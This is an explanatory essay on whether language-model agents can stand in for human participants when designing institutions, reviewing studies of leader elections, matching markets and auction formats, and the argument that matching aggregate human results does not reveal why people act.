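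The sex of the winners is better evidence of correction. Claude's groups elected men 57 percent of the time when names and pronouns were visible and 73 percent when they were hidden, while among people the share of men fell when they were hidden. Qian and colleagues suggest that the model compensates for bias when identity is visible and otherwise relies on cues such as confident speech. This is plausible, but the correction did not extend to volunteering. Even when names and pronouns were visible, Claude's agents rated their willingness to lead at 5.60 when playing men and 4.78 when playing women.

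The researchers also ran Google's open model Gemma 3 27B, which fits neither label. Its gap in the named groups was 12.5 percent, not far from the human figure, but it matched the human winners less well than any other model. Its agents scored 4.23 on the leader's questions when playing men and 3.69 when playing women, a difference that people did not show. This model bias made the agents less like people without bringing them closer to any ideal.

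### What happened when names were hidden

A designer would want this simulation to show whether hiding names leads to better leaders. It apparently did among people, since the gap fell by 3.8 points. The groups chose better between candidates, as peer-exclusion fell from 9.5 to 4.2 percent. But the best members were no more willing to stand, and self-exclusion rose slightly, from 5.0 to 6.5 percent.

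Of the three main models, only Gemini moved in the same direction as the humans. Its peer-exclusion fell from 6.4 to 4.2 percent and its self-exclusion rose from 4.3 to 5.1 percent, but its total gap shrank by only 1.4 points. GPT's gap grew by 1.5 points and Claude's by 2.2. A designer who relied on GPT because it matched winners most often would have concluded that hiding names does harm.

These changes are small, and each condition had fewer than a hundred groups. Qian and colleagues report no significance test for the fall in the human gap, and the simulated groups' gaps did not differ reliably between conditions. So GPT's result and part of the human improvement may be noise. But none of the models convincingly reproduced the human treatment effect, and a model that matched the winners of individual elections did not necessarily reproduce it.

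### Uses for agents without human errors

Idealised agents could show what a rule achieves when nobody makes mistakes. Hutschemaekers (2024) suggests this use in a master's thesis, *Reproducing the “Flip a Coin or Vote” experiment with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o*. In the experiment he repeated, groups of three decide whether to carry out a public project that has a different value for each member and may cost some of them money. The members first choose between two decision rules, then apply a rule that one of them chose. OpenAI's GPT-4o consistently stated its true valuation when applying the rule, while people lied more often. Hutschemaekers calls its play "inhumanly rational" and thinks it could help identify efficient institutions, which a designer would then compare with real-world results.

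Such a benchmark would help a designer find out why a mechanism fails. Better instructions will not fix a shared fund that runs out of money even when its players make no mistakes. But if the fund lasts with those players and fails with people, the cause may be mistakes that a simpler format would prevent.

But an agent that plays honestly may still be making a mistake. Hutschemaekers thinks GPT-4o told the truth because it assumed that the others were rational too, whereas people seemed to expect lies. Under some rules, honesty is a best choice only if the others are honest. A group of honest agents would make such a rule look safe without testing whether someone could exploit it. Hutschemaekers hopes that rational agents will expose such loopholes, but they have to look for them first. He also warns that designers who rely too much on these agents may overlook how irrational people can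 be.

A designer hardly needs a language model as a benchmark for a strategy-proof rule, because theory already identifies a best choice and an ordinary program can make it every time. Language models are more useful where nobody has worked out the best play, but in those cases it is also harder to check that they have found it.

Qian and colleagues propose that idealised agents could also act as advisers or mediators. A group that tends to overlook quiet but capable members might benefit from an agent that draws attention to them. Their experiment offers little support for this so far. The agents did not advise anyone, and Claude's low gap is not evidence that it could identify capable people. Claude also elected the most men when names were hidden, so a group that hid names to reduce bias might get the most biased advice from the model that looked fairest when names were visible. Qian and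 colleagues advise against using such systems in hiring panels or civic deliberation until researchers understand these effects better.

### When AI delegates take part

The case for leaving out human bias is strongest when AI systems will use the rule on people's behalf. A family might have an AI system submit its ranking of schools, or a company might have one bid on its behalf. A trial with the same system then tests the actual participants, and adding human errors would make it less accurate.

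Hoshino and colleagues tested delegates in matching markets with five applicants and five places. They used the December 2025 version of GPT-5.2 and a September 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The applicants were job seekers, pupils or parents of nursery children, depending on the scenario. Every agent knew everyone's preferences, a condition the researchers chose because it makes strategic lying easiest. They ran 100 trials of each combination of market, preferences and model.

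In some markets the agents negotiated freely for up to 30 rounds, and in others they submitted rankings to one of five matching procedures. One measure of success was stability, meaning that nobody would rather be unmatched and no applicant and institution would both prefer each other to their own matches. Deferred acceptance produced a stable result in at least 86 percent of trials in every setting. When the agents negotiated with randomly assigned partners, the highest rate of stable results in any setting was 60 percent. They did better when applicants chose whom to approach, and in a few settings nearly every result was stable.

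The researchers also compared how often agents and people reported their true preferences. They took their instructions for two of the procedures from an earlier experiment with people, in which between 45 and 55 percent were truthful under deferred acceptance and between 65 and 70 percent under a variant called efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance. The variant identifies applicants who held a place provisionally, caused someone else's rejection and then lost the place anyway. It cancels those claims and runs the procedure again, which can give some applicants a better place. People were truthful more often under the variant even though it is not strategy-proof and so gave them less reason to be truthful.

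Hoshino and colleagues found that the agents were truthful substantially more often than people under both procedures. They had expected this for ordinary deferred acceptance, but for the variant they had predicted that agents would be truthful less often than people, because strategic agents would presumably lie whenever they could gain from it.

The agents did not simply follow theory either. Under another procedure, top trading cycles, applicants in effect trade the places where they have priority. Top trading cycles is strategy-proof and the variant is not, but the agents were not always more truthful under top trading cycles. If applicants report truthfully, it also produces an outcome in which no applicant can get a better place without another getting a worse one. In some versions of the job market, fewer than half of the trials produced such an outcome. A designer of a market for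 delegates therefore cannot rely on a rule's theoretical properties any more than on evidence from people.

Zhu and colleagues examined delegates' mistakes more closely. They ran second-price auctions with three bidders and values from $0 to $49, comparing sealed bids with a rising price. They chose older models because these still made errors. The table shows the average difference between bid and value.

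| | Sealed bids | Rising price |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | –$0.5 | –$0.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | –$1.6 | –$1.2 |
| GPT-4o | –$3.3 | –$0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | –$5.3 | –$0.3 |

All four models bid too little in the sealed auctions, where people tend to bid too much. In the plans they wrote before bidding, the models most often said they would stay just below the value to keep a profit, which makes sense only when the winner pays her own bid. A seller who had tested the sealed auction on people would expect prices that were too high, but would get prices that were too low if these models bid for the buyers. Auctions with a rising price reduced the models' errors, as they do people's, even though the models erred in the opposite direction.

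Some changes in wording also helped, but others did not. When the researchers told the models that a bid determines whether they win but not what they pay, the average gap between bid and value, in either direction, fell from $3.20 to $1.95. When they spelled out what happens after a winning bid and after a losing one, it fell to $1.29. Asking the models to think about their opponents' likely bids raised it from $3.16 to $3.93. In deferred acceptance, explaining that a rejection only redirects an applicant to her next choice cut the share of school pairs ranked in the wrong order from 4.2 to 0.2 percent. The two improvements in the auctions are uncertain, because they narrowly miss the usual threshold for significance after correcting for the twenty prompts the researchers tried.

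The models' explanations were a poor guide to these changes. Bids improved after the models were given the sentence about winning and paying, but none of the 600 plans they then wrote repeated its point. When a different prompt had the models consider the worst case for each bid, the share of plans that discussed worst cases rose from 2 to 43 percent, but the bids hardly changed. A designer should therefore judge delegates by their bids, not by how well they explain them.

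### An ideal goal with biased players

The designer should simulate whoever will take part, whether delegates or people. A simulation for choosing rules contains a model of how participants behave and a standard for judging the results. The designer can put her ideal into the standard and model people as they are, as Democratic AI did. Ideal outcomes are therefore not a reason to accept agents that differ from people when she is choosing a rule for people, although Qian and colleagues present them as one.

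Idealised agents can lead her to the wrong rule. Suppose she is deciding whether to hide names and wants each group to have its best possible leader, which is about as ideal a goal as the experiment allows. Hiding names has some drawback, perhaps that members find it harder to get to know one another. If she simulates voters who always elect the best member, the gap is zero with or without names. These voters make no mistakes for the rule to prevent, so hiding names brings no benefit in the simulation, and she rejects it because of the drawback. Judging by the averages in the experiment, she would have given up an improvement of 3.8 points among people.

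The auctions of Zhu and colleagues show the same difficulty with actual models. The more capable models they tested already bid close to their values, so they had little to gain from clearer instructions. A designer doesn't need to rewrite the rules if those models will do the bidding. But if the bidders will be people, relying on this result would lead her to drop an explanation they may badly need.

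Even someone designing an ideal adviser needs biased agents. To find out whether the adviser helps a group choose its leader, the designer has to simulate a group that sometimes chooses badly and see whether it takes the advice. The adviser can be impartial, but if every member is impartial too, its advice will never change the result.

For a designer deciding whether to hide names, simulated voters' bias has to shrink about as much as people's does when names are hidden; matching the average size of human bias is not enough. In the named groups, Gemma's gap of 12.5 percent was closer to the human figure than any other model's. But hiding names reduced it by only about 1.4 points, and peer-exclusion, which more than halved among people, fell only from 10.2 to 9.5 percent. A designer who used Gemma would have concluded that hiding names was hardly worth the trouble.

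## The case for trusting only rankings: evidence from auctions

A designer choosing between two auction formats may only need to know which one will cause people to make larger errors, not how large those errors will be. Shah and colleagues argue in the September 2026 version of their paper that some language models can identify that format. Their simulated bidders missed the best bid by different amounts than people do, and often in the opposite direction. But for three of the five models tested, the formats that caused the largest errors were mostly the ones people find hardest.

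If they are right, a designer can learn something from simulated bidders without making them copy human bias at all closely.

### Size, direction and order

Shah and colleagues compare a model's errors with people's in three tests. The model passes the magnitude test if its errors are about as large as people's, the direction test if it bids too high where people do, and the ordering test if ranking the auction formats by its errors gives much the same order as ranking them by people's.

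To compare errors across formats they use the scaled mean absolute deviation, or SMAD:

SMAD = 100 × (average distance between bid and benchmark bid) ÷ (average benchmark bid)

The benchmark is the bid that is optimal in theory. In a second-price auction, it is the bidder's value. In a first-price auction, the winner pays her own bid, so a bidder who bids her full value would gain nothing by winning. To profit, she has to bid less, which lowers her chance of winning. If values are equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and some maximum, and every bidder maximizes expected profit, the benchmark with n bidders is (n – 1)/n of the bidder's value. With three bidders, that is two thirds, so Ben, whose value is $30, should bid $20.

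Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla value an item at $40, $30 and $20, and bid $44, $27 and $20 for it in a second-price auction. Their bids differ from the benchmark, which is to bid one's value, by $4, $3 and $0, or $2.33 on average. The average benchmark bid is $30, so the SMAD is 100 × 2.33 ÷ 30, or about 7.8 percent.

Ana's overbid and Ben's underbid both increase the SMAD, so it measures only the size of errors. To measure direction, Shah and colleagues exclude every bid within 2 percent of the benchmark and count how many of the rest are too high and how many are too low. In this example, they would exclude Carla's bid and count one bid as too high and one as too low.

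### Human results rebuilt from averages

Shah and colleagues needed the same measure for people, but published experiments rarely include individual bids. These experiments usually report summary figures, such as the share of bids above value, so the researchers generated artificial human bids to fit those figures.

In Li's 2017 experiment, about half of the sealed second-price bids were truthful, about 40 percent were too high, and about 10 percent were too low. The average bid was about 8 percent above value. Shah and colleagues wrote a program that draws bids in these proportions and adjusted the size of the overbids until the average matched the experiment's.

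Many sets of bids would fit the same published figures, so the researchers repeated the reconstruction 2,000 times, varying the inputs as far as the sources allowed, to get a range for each human result. Errors were larger in first-price than in second-price auctions in every reconstruction. They were smaller in rising-price auctions than in sealed-bid auctions in every reconstruction when bidders could see their rivals leave, and in 92.6 percent of reconstructions when they could not.

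These ranges leave out differences between the experiments. The figures for sealed bids and for the rising price with visible exits come from Li's study. *Obviousness around the clock* (Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch, 2022) supplied the figure for hidden exits and measured errors somewhat differently. The human first-price and second-price auctions also had five bidders, while the simulated ones had three. Someone who bids her full value in a first-price auction is 25 percent above the benchmark with five bidders and 50 percent above it with three, so the sizes of human and simulated errors in first-price auctions are not really comparable.

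Shah and colleagues also describe the human first-price bids in two ways that are hard to reconcile. In one place they say that people bid close to their full values, which would produce the error of about 25 percent that they report. Elsewhere they put three quarters of the bids at the much lower benchmark. The true error may therefore lie outside their range of 22 to 27 percent. But first-price auctions would still be the harder format unless the error were less than a quarter of their estimate.

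### Five models in seven formats

Three of the models were large and answered without extended reasoning: OpenAI's GPT-4o (August 2024), Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku (October 2024) and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash (February 2025). The fourth, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini (August 2025), reasons at length before it answers. The fifth was Llama-3-8B, a small open model that Meta released in 2024. In each auction, the same model played all three bidders and could not learn from earlier auctions.

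Two of the seven formats were first-price and second-price auctions with independent values between $0 and $49. Three others were a sealed second-price auction, an open clock (the price rises and bidders can see when others drop out) and a closed clock (the price rises but dropouts are hidden). In these three, each bidder's value was the sum of an amount common to all bidders and a private amount. *Information Impact and Allocation Rules in Auctions with Affiliated Private Values* (Levin, Kagel and Harstad, 1987) calls such values affiliated, because a high value for one bidder makes high values for the others more likely. In the remaining two formats, the item was worth the same to everyone.

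The table gives the SMAD for the first five formats.

| | People | GPT-4o | GPT-5-mini | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price, independent values | 24.8% | 27.6% | 0.1% | 38.2% |
| Second-price, independent values | 5.6% | 8.7% | 0.2% | 54.9% |
| Second-price, affiliated values | 9.3% | 10.7% | 1.4% | 53.1% |
| Closed clock, affiliated values | 5.8% | 0.5% | no bids | 67.0% (2 bids) |
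| Open clock, affiliated values | 3.5% | 0.8% | no bids | 104.1% (8 bids) |

All five models failed the magnitude test. None fell within the human range in more than two of these formats, and GPT-4o did so in only one.

The models did little better at matching the direction of people's errors. In second-price auctions with independent values, about 92 percent of people's mistaken bids were too high, whereas 81 percent of GPT-4o's, 94 percent of Llama's and all of Gemini's were too low. About two thirds of Claude's mistaken bids were too high, but with affiliated values it also mostly underbid.

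In first-price auctions, people and the three large models all tended to bid above the benchmark. For people, this may not be a mistake, because a bidder who dislikes risk may accept a smaller profit for a better chance of winning, and the benchmark assumes that no bidder dislikes risk. As *overbidding in first price private value* (2016) points out, risk aversion cannot explain overbidding in a second-price auction, because bidding more than the item is worth to the bidder only adds wins at a price above that worth.

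The three large models did better on the ordering test. Like people, they made larger errors in first-price than in second-price auctions. Claude's error was 24.1 percent in first-price auctions and 9.7 percent in second-price auctions, while Gemini's was 27.1 percent and 3.0 percent. All three did better in clock auctions than in sealed-bid auctions wherever they produced enough bids to judge.

GPT-5-mini bid almost perfectly in the sealed auctions, so there were no meaningful errors to rank. In the clock auctions it stated the best strategy at the start instead of going through the price steps, so there were no bids to measure. Llama made very large errors, and its ranking of the three sealed formats was the exact reverse of the human one. A model can therefore be too good at auctions, as well as too bad, to reproduce the human ranking.

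### What a rank correlation of 0.60 means

Shah and colleagues compare whole rankings with Kendall's rank correlation. Five formats make ten pairs. Two rankings match on a pair if the format that is harder for people is also harder for the model. The score is the number of matches minus the number of mismatches, divided by ten. GPT-4o's ranking matched the human ranking on eight pairs and differed on two, so its score is (8 – 2)/10, or 0.60. A perfect match would score 1 and a complete reversal –1.

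Both disagreements involve the closed clock, the format in which GPT-4o did best. People did better with the open clock than with the closed clock, and slightly better in the second-price auction with independent values. The human figures in the second comparison are 5.8 and 5.6 percent and come from two different laboratories, so GPT-4o's ranking may not be wrong there.

The researchers recalculated the correlation on thousands of resampled sets of bids to see whether chance variation in the bids could overturn the result. It stayed positive every time, which is reassuring about those five formats, but five is a small number. Of the 120 possible orders, 14 would score 0.60 or higher, so a random ranking would do at least as well as GPT-4o about 12 percent of the time. Claude and Gemini each scored 0.67 on four formats, which a random ranking would match or beat one time in six.

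GPT-4o's score also depends on a small difference between the two sealed second-price formats. The format with affiliated values was harder for both people and GPT-4o, whose error was 10.7 percent there and 8.7 percent with independent values. But when the researchers reran the independent-values auction for a later test, GPT-4o's error was 11.8 percent. Using that figure in the ranking lowers the correlation to 0.40. The order of the two formats also changed when the researchers varied the randomness of the model's answers, though first-price auctions stayed harder than second-price ones at every setting.

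### The winner's curse

In the two remaining formats, the item was worth the same to every bidder, but nobody knew how much. Suppose it is worth $25, and three bidders privately estimate $12, $24 and $39. If each bids a little below her estimate, the one who guessed $39 wins and loses money. The highest estimate is usually too high, so a bidder who doesn't allow for this tends to overpay when she wins, which economists call the winner's curse.

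The winner's curse gets worse with more bidders, because the highest of many estimates tends to overshoot the true value by more. Shah and colleagues cite a 1986 experiment in which human winners lost about $1.68 on average with four bidders and $3.68 with seven. When GPT-4o played first-price auctions of this kind, winners lost $2.54 on average with four bidders and $5.55 with seven. Of these winners, 24 percent made a profit with four bidders and none did with seven.

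In experiments with people, the winner's curse is stronger under first-price than under second-price rules. All five models reproduced this ranking. Even GPT-5-mini, which plays simpler auctions perfectly, made errors in these harder ones. Its errors were 30.2 percent in first-price auctions and 14.8 percent in second-price ones, compared with 47.6 and 18.2 percent for people.

Most models got this ordering right, but it may be the easiest one to get right. Shah and colleagues describe their measure here as based on profits, and for any given set of bids, a second-price winner pays less than a first-price winner. Bidders who ignored the payment rule would therefore still lose less under second-price rules. The comparison with humans is also loose, because the human second-price figure comes from rising-price auctions used in place of sealed ones.

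### A bidder who ignores the payment rule

The comparison of first-price and second-price auctions with private values has a similar weakness. Suppose a simulated bidder always bids the same share of her value under both rules. The table shows her error under each rule.

| Share of value she always bids | Number of bidders | First-price error | Second-price error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 3 | 27.5% | 15% |
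| 43% | 3 | 35.5% | 57% |
| 85% | 5 | 6.3% | 15% |

With three bidders, the benchmark is 67 percent of value in the first-price auction and 100 percent in the second-price auction. A bidder who bids the same share of her value in both formats is further from the first-price benchmark if that share is above 80 percent, which matches the human order, and further from the second-price benchmark if it is below. She finds neither format harder, since she does not respond to the format.

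GPT-4o behaves rather like the bidder in the first row. Zhu and colleagues found that it bid an average of 82 percent of its value in first-price auctions and 88 percent in both second-price and third-price auctions. In a third-price auction, the winner pays the third-highest bid, and theory predicts bids above the bidder's value. People respond more to changes in the payment rule. Kagel and Levin ran all three formats and found that theory correctly predicted the direction of the main effects of these changes, though it was often wrong about the exact bids.

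Llama resembles the bidder in the second row. Its errors of 38.2 and 54.9 percent are close to those of a bidder who always bids a little over 40 percent of her value, so its ranking may be reversed only because it bids very low.

The last row suggests that GPT-4o's agreement with people may also depend on the number of bidders. The human experiments had five bidders, which raises the first-price benchmark to 80 percent of value. If GPT-4o still bid about 85 percent of its value against four rivals, it would be closer to the benchmark in the first-price auction than in the second-price one, which is the reverse of the human order. Nobody has reported whether GPT-4o would bid this way, so a designer should check before relying on this comparison.

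The advantage of the clock is much harder to explain as a fixed habit of underbidding. A bidder who always stopped at 85 percent of her value would have the same 15 percent error in a sealed-bid auction and a rising-price one. But GPT-4o's error fell from 10.7 percent with sealed bids to less than 1 percent with either clock. Claude's fell from 9.6 to 5.7 percent with the open clock and Gemini's from 8.0 to 1.3 percent with the closed one, although each of these results rests on only 46 bids. Standard theory predicts the same bids in all these formats, so the simulation gave the designer information she could not have worked out from the incentives.

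### Describing a sealed auction as a clock

Shah and colleagues then used the ranking to predict that presenting a sealed auction as a rising price should help language models, if the same things are hard for models as for people. This presentation had helped human bidders in a study by Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch, who saw "surprisingly large potential" in such framing.

The researchers changed only the prompt and kept the allocation and payment the same. They told the bidders that each sealed bid would serve as an automatic exit price on a clock that started at zero, and that the auction would end when one bidder remained. They tested the three large models and added Gemma 3 27B (2025).

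| | SMAD, usual description | SMAD, clock description | Bids within 2% of value, usual | Bids within 2% of value, clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11.8% | 6.2% | 28% | 45% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 8.1% | 7.1% | 28% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5.0% | 9.3% | 62% | 37% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 26.3% | 13.5% | 6% | 22% |

GPT-4o and Gemma improved a good deal. Claude improved slightly in average error but made far fewer accurate bids, because small underbids replaced a mixture of accurate bids and overbids.

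Gemini's error nearly doubled under the new description. Shah and colleagues explain that Gemini was already the closest to truthful bidding and so had the least room to improve, but that would account only for a result of no change. Something about the new description evidently caused the increase, which the argument from difficulty gave no reason to expect.

A designer who had tried the clock description on Gemini alone would have rejected a change that helps people. With all four models, she would have seen three improvements and one failure, and probably kept it. The evidence is still weak, because when Zhu and colleagues pooled the four models, the drop in the average gap between bid and value, from $3.20 to $2.24, was not statistically significant.

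People and models may also improve for different reasons. The human bidders watched the price rise and bid in many auctions, which gave them the feedback that Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch consider important. The models bid once, based on a description. In a separate trial, GPT-4o played 15 auctions in a row with full feedback and did not improve. If one format is better than another mainly because people learn it faster, simulations like these would probably not show the difference.

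### Fixed and flexible closing times

Another test involved online marketplaces. On eBay, a bidder enters the most she is willing to pay, and the site raises her bid only as much as needed to keep her in the lead. Bidding stops at a fixed time, and many people bid at the last moment so that rivals cannot respond. Amazon's early auctions stayed open longer if a bid arrived near the end, and field studies found much less last-minute bidding there.

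Shah and colleagues simulated both rules with three GPT-4o bidders and ten bidding periods. In the first nine periods the bidders took turns and could see what had happened so far. In the tenth they all acted at once, so nobody could answer a late bid. Under the flexible rule, the auction continued for another period whenever a different bidder took the lead in the final period.

With a fixed close, the eventual winner placed the decisive bid in the last scheduled period in 63 percent of auctions (19 of 30). With the flexible rule, this happened in 7 percent (2 of 30), and the decisive bid typically came about halfway through. The direction of the change matches the field evidence, and the difference is far too large to be due to chance.

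The result extends the ordering claim to a setting more complicated than a laboratory auction, but it covers only one model and one pair of rules. The prompt also described the sale as an eBay auction, and last-minute bidding on eBay was well known long before GPT-4o's release. The eBay name appeared under both rules, so it alone cannot explain the result, but GPT-4o may have reproduced known human responses to closing times instead of working out a strategy.

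### Screening before a human trial

Shah and colleagues propose using simulated bidders to decide which designs to test with people. The designer runs several models separately on every candidate design, at a cost of a few dollars per model for each design, and ranks the designs by the errors they cause. She then tests the most promising ones with human volunteers to measure the size and direction of the errors. The researchers estimate that a human study comparable to their GPT-4o auctions would cost about $15,000.

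They attach three conditions. The designer should first check that each model reproduces rankings already known from people. This check would have ruled out GPT-5-mini and Llama for private-value auctions. She should also report how large each model's errors were and whether it used extended reasoning, and she should trust a ranking only if several models agree on it.

Other researchers have found some evidence for the general idea. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), which ran language models through experiments from operations management, reaches a similar conclusion, as its title indicates. One of those experiments was a first-price auction in which bidders learned either how much they had overpaid or what chances they had missed.

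Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026), in *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models*, studied much simpler games, in which two players each choose between two actions. They ran four open models on all 144 such games that differ in how the players rank the outcomes. As the games became more complex, people less often chose the action that theory recommends, with a correlation of –0.44. For two versions of Qwen2.5 and for Llama 3.1, all from 2024, the correlation was between –0.40 and –0.42. So these models and people seem to find roughly the same games hard. But complex games also tend to offer a weaker incentive to choose the recommended action, and once the researchers allowed for this, the decline remained clear only for Llama 3.1.

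The proposed workflow can lose a good design if the models rank it too low. A human trial will expose a bad design that passed the screening, but it cannot correct the opposite error, because no volunteer will try the rejected designs. The designer can limit this risk by adding one or two of them to the trial. If people handle them well, she knows the screening is unreliable.

Agreement between models is also weaker evidence than it looks, because models that share a habit tend to produce the same ranking even when the habit is unrelated to what people find difficult. The older models that Zhu and colleagues tested, for example, all underbid in sealed auctions. Reproducing known results also doesn't guarantee success on a new format. The human findings in these tests were in print before the companies released the models, but a designer usually wants to know about a rule that nobody has tried.

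### The easiest format is not always the best one

Even a correct ranking by difficulty may not be enough for the designer to choose a format. SMAD doesn't measure revenue, which a seller wants, or whether the item goes to whoever values it most, which a government may want.

The human experiments behind the first two rows of the table of results show that these standards can lead to very different judgments. People's errors were more than four times as large in the first-price auctions as in the second-price ones, yet the bidder with the highest value won 82 percent of the first-price auctions and 79 percent of the second-price ones. If everyone overbids by a similar proportion, the errors are large but the bidder with the highest value still wins. Smaller errors can do more harm if they vary from one bidder to the next.

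Revenue depends on the direction of errors as well as their size, so simulated bidders who underbid where people overbid can lead a seller to choose the wrong format. Revenue also depends on factors unrelated to error. Levin and colleagues tested the prediction that, with affiliated values, a rising-price auction earns the seller more than a first-price auction. Even if people found the two formats equally easy, a seller would want to know whether that prediction holds.

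A ranking by difficulty is most useful to a designer whose main aim is that people can use the rule properly, for example in school admissions. But Shah and colleagues tested only auctions, and they say it is not yet known whether the approach works for matching, voting or contracts.

### Newer models leave less to rank

The models that passed the ordering test date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones make fewer errors. In 2026, Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in ordinary second-price auctions and found an average gap of about three cents between bid and value. Simulations with these models would make almost every private-value format look easy.

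The same trend appears outside auctions. *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (2025) compared models' judgments of games with people's judgments and with the predictions of game theory. GPT-5's judgments were closer to theory and further from people's than those of o3, another 2025 OpenAI model. It was also difficult to make GPT-5 imitate a novice. In the two-player games of Ferraz and colleagues, complexity affected OpenAI's open reasoning model GPT-OSS (2025) much less than it affected people, with a correlation of –0.18.

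A designer could keep using older models while they remain available, or calibrate newer ones to human bids. She could also look for harder auctions, such as common-value auctions, where capable models still make mistakes.

But when newer models do make mistakes, people may not share them. Zhu and colleagues reworded the second-price rule so that each bidder faced a "price to win", set by the highest rival bid. Claude Sonnet 5 had been bidding its exact value, but with this wording its bids were off by an average of $8.70, mainly because it often worked out the best bid for a first-price auction instead. Gemini 2.5 Flash's average error rose from $0.12 to $2.24, while GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini were unaffected. In an experiment that Shah and colleagues cite, a similar description had no reliable effect on people, but a designer who relied on Claude Sonnet 5 would have rejected the new wording as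 far harder to understand.

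## The case against: matching group totals does not show why people act

Shah and colleagues would trust a simulation to rank auction formats even though it gets the size of people's errors wrong. Sceptics see a problem even when a simulation gets the size right, because a simulated group can cooperate exactly as often as real people do but for very different reasons. As with the optimistic and the muddled bidder, the difference may show only when a designer changes the rule.

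### Three sources of one result

*LLM Social-Simulation Agents in the Wild Cannot Serve as Social Scientific Evidence*, a position paper, lists three ways a group of language models can produce a human-looking result. The models may recall it from their training text, act out the role in the prompt, or really influence one another. The paper argues that a good match with human results does not provide identification, which is evidence that separates explanations like these.

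When people contribute to a shared fund over several rounds, their contributions often start fairly high and then fall. Language model agents may reproduce this decline because their training data included economics textbooks that describe it, because the prompt casts them as wary students, who give less as the game goes on, or because each agent cuts its contribution after seeing the others cut theirs.

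Suppose the designer wants to know what happens if players can no longer see each other's contributions. The line should change if the agents were reacting to one another, but it will probably fall just as before if they were recalling a textbook or acting wary. The original line fits the human data equally well in all three cases, so she cannot use it to choose between the forecasts.

Wu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, raise the same doubt about an experiment in which groups of language models settled on shared conventions that nobody had programmed. They ask whether the conventions came from the agents' interactions or from patterns in their training text. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, note that people worried about how to test social simulations against evidence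 long before language models existed.

The position paper looks like a workshop paper, not one that passed the main review at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). ICML lists it for 2026, but with an abstract aimed at a workshop called AIWILD, and the text still includes a call for a different conference, NeurIPS, to adopt its standard. A second version is aimed at another workshop, FAGEN. FAGEN's *Failure Modes in Agentic AI* (2026) gives May 11 as the submission deadline and May 22 as the decision date, which leaves little time for review. The paper's argument does not depend on its venue, though, and a small example is enough to check it.

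### Two populations that cooperate half the time

Two populations can both cooperate 50 percent of the time in a game where each person either cooperates or defects in every round, even if their members decide differently. In one population, everybody tosses a coin. In the other, half the people always cooperate, and the other half always defect because defection earns them 2 more.

The designer then introduces a fine of 3 for defecting. The coin-tossers ignore it, and their cooperation rate stays at 50 percent. In the split population, defectors would now gain 2 and pay 3, so they switch to cooperating, and cooperation rises to 100 percent.

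| | Coin-tossers | Split population |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation before the fine | 50% | 50% |
| Cooperation after the fine | 50% | 100% |
| Rounds out of 10 in which one person cooperates, before the fine | usually 3 to 7 | 0 or 10 |

If real people are like the split population and the simulated ones toss coins, the simulation matches the human total perfectly but predicts that the fine will do nothing, so the designer drops a rule that would have worked completely. If the reverse is true, she introduces a fine that takes money from people without changing what they do.

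She could have avoided either mistake by looking at individual records from before the fine. In the split population, everyone cooperates in all ten rounds or in none. A coin-tosser has a 1 in 1,024 chance of cooperating in every round, and the same chance of never cooperating.

Even with individual records, the designer may not know how much people gain by defecting. Suppose the defectors in a split population gain 5 by defecting, not 2. Their records look the same, but after paying the fine they are still 2 ahead, so they keep defecting and cooperation stays at 50 percent. To learn how much defection is worth to them, the designer has to see how they behave when the stakes change. She might find this in records from earlier games with other payoffs. Otherwise, she needs a trial.

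### Lucas and the trouble with old data

The economist Robert Lucas made a similar argument in 1976, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique*. Governments at the time compared policies using equations fitted to past data, such as the relation between inflation and unemployment. Lucas objected that these equations reflected decisions people had made under the old policies. If a government raised inflation on purpose to reduce unemployment, firms and workers would come to expect the inflation and adjust prices and wages to it. The old relation would no longer hold, so an equation that fit decades of data could still wrongly predict the effects of a new policy.

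His remedy was to model what stays the same when the policy changes, such as people's preferences, and to derive their behaviour from it. In the split population, the 50 percent results from the old rule and disappears with it, but the gain of 2 stays the same, so anyone who knows it can predict what a fine of 1 or 3 will do.

Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026), in *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, apply much the same reasoning to language models. They call a simulation a "phenomenal model" if it reproduces a pattern without representing how the pattern comes about. They hold that nobody can use such a model to test interventions. One of their examples is a barometer, which helps predict the weather but does not produce it. Another, from the philosopher Carl Craver, is a pair of sticks marked with logarithmic scales. The sticks give correct products, but hardly anyone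 multiplies that way, so they would not help predict which multiplications people get wrong.

The Lucas critique applies less directly to a language model than to a fitted equation. An equation cannot account for a fine that was not in its data, but a language model can read about the fine and change its choice, perhaps as people would. The critique shows only that a good fit under the old rule is not evidence that it will do so. A model fitted to past choices can also stay accurate when the rule changes. The imitators in the shared-pool study correctly forecast how people would do under a formula that none of them had played, although the formula resembled a rule in the training data.

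### A Prisoner's Dilemma played on a network

Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, looked for this kind of mismatch in real data. They repeated a large human experiment in which participants were connected in a network. In every round, each participant made one choice, to cooperate or defect, that applied to all her neighbours. For each neighbour who cooperated, she earned 7 if she also cooperated and 10 if she defected. She earned nothing from neighbours who defected.

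A player with four neighbours, two of whom cooperate, earns 14 by cooperating and 20 by defecting. Defecting never earns less than cooperating in a single round, but if everyone defects, nobody earns anything.

The experiment used a lattice of 625 places with about four neighbours each and an uneven network of 604 places with between 2 and 16 neighbours each. People cooperated about equally on both, although theorists had expected more cooperation on the uneven network. In a control condition the experimenters reshuffled everyone's neighbours after each round.

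For the simulation, the researchers put a language model in each place and told it what its neighbours had chosen and earned in the previous round. They labelled the choices GREEN and BROWN to make the models less likely to recognise a famous game. They tried nine open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, from the Llama, DeepSeek, Qwen and SmolLM families.

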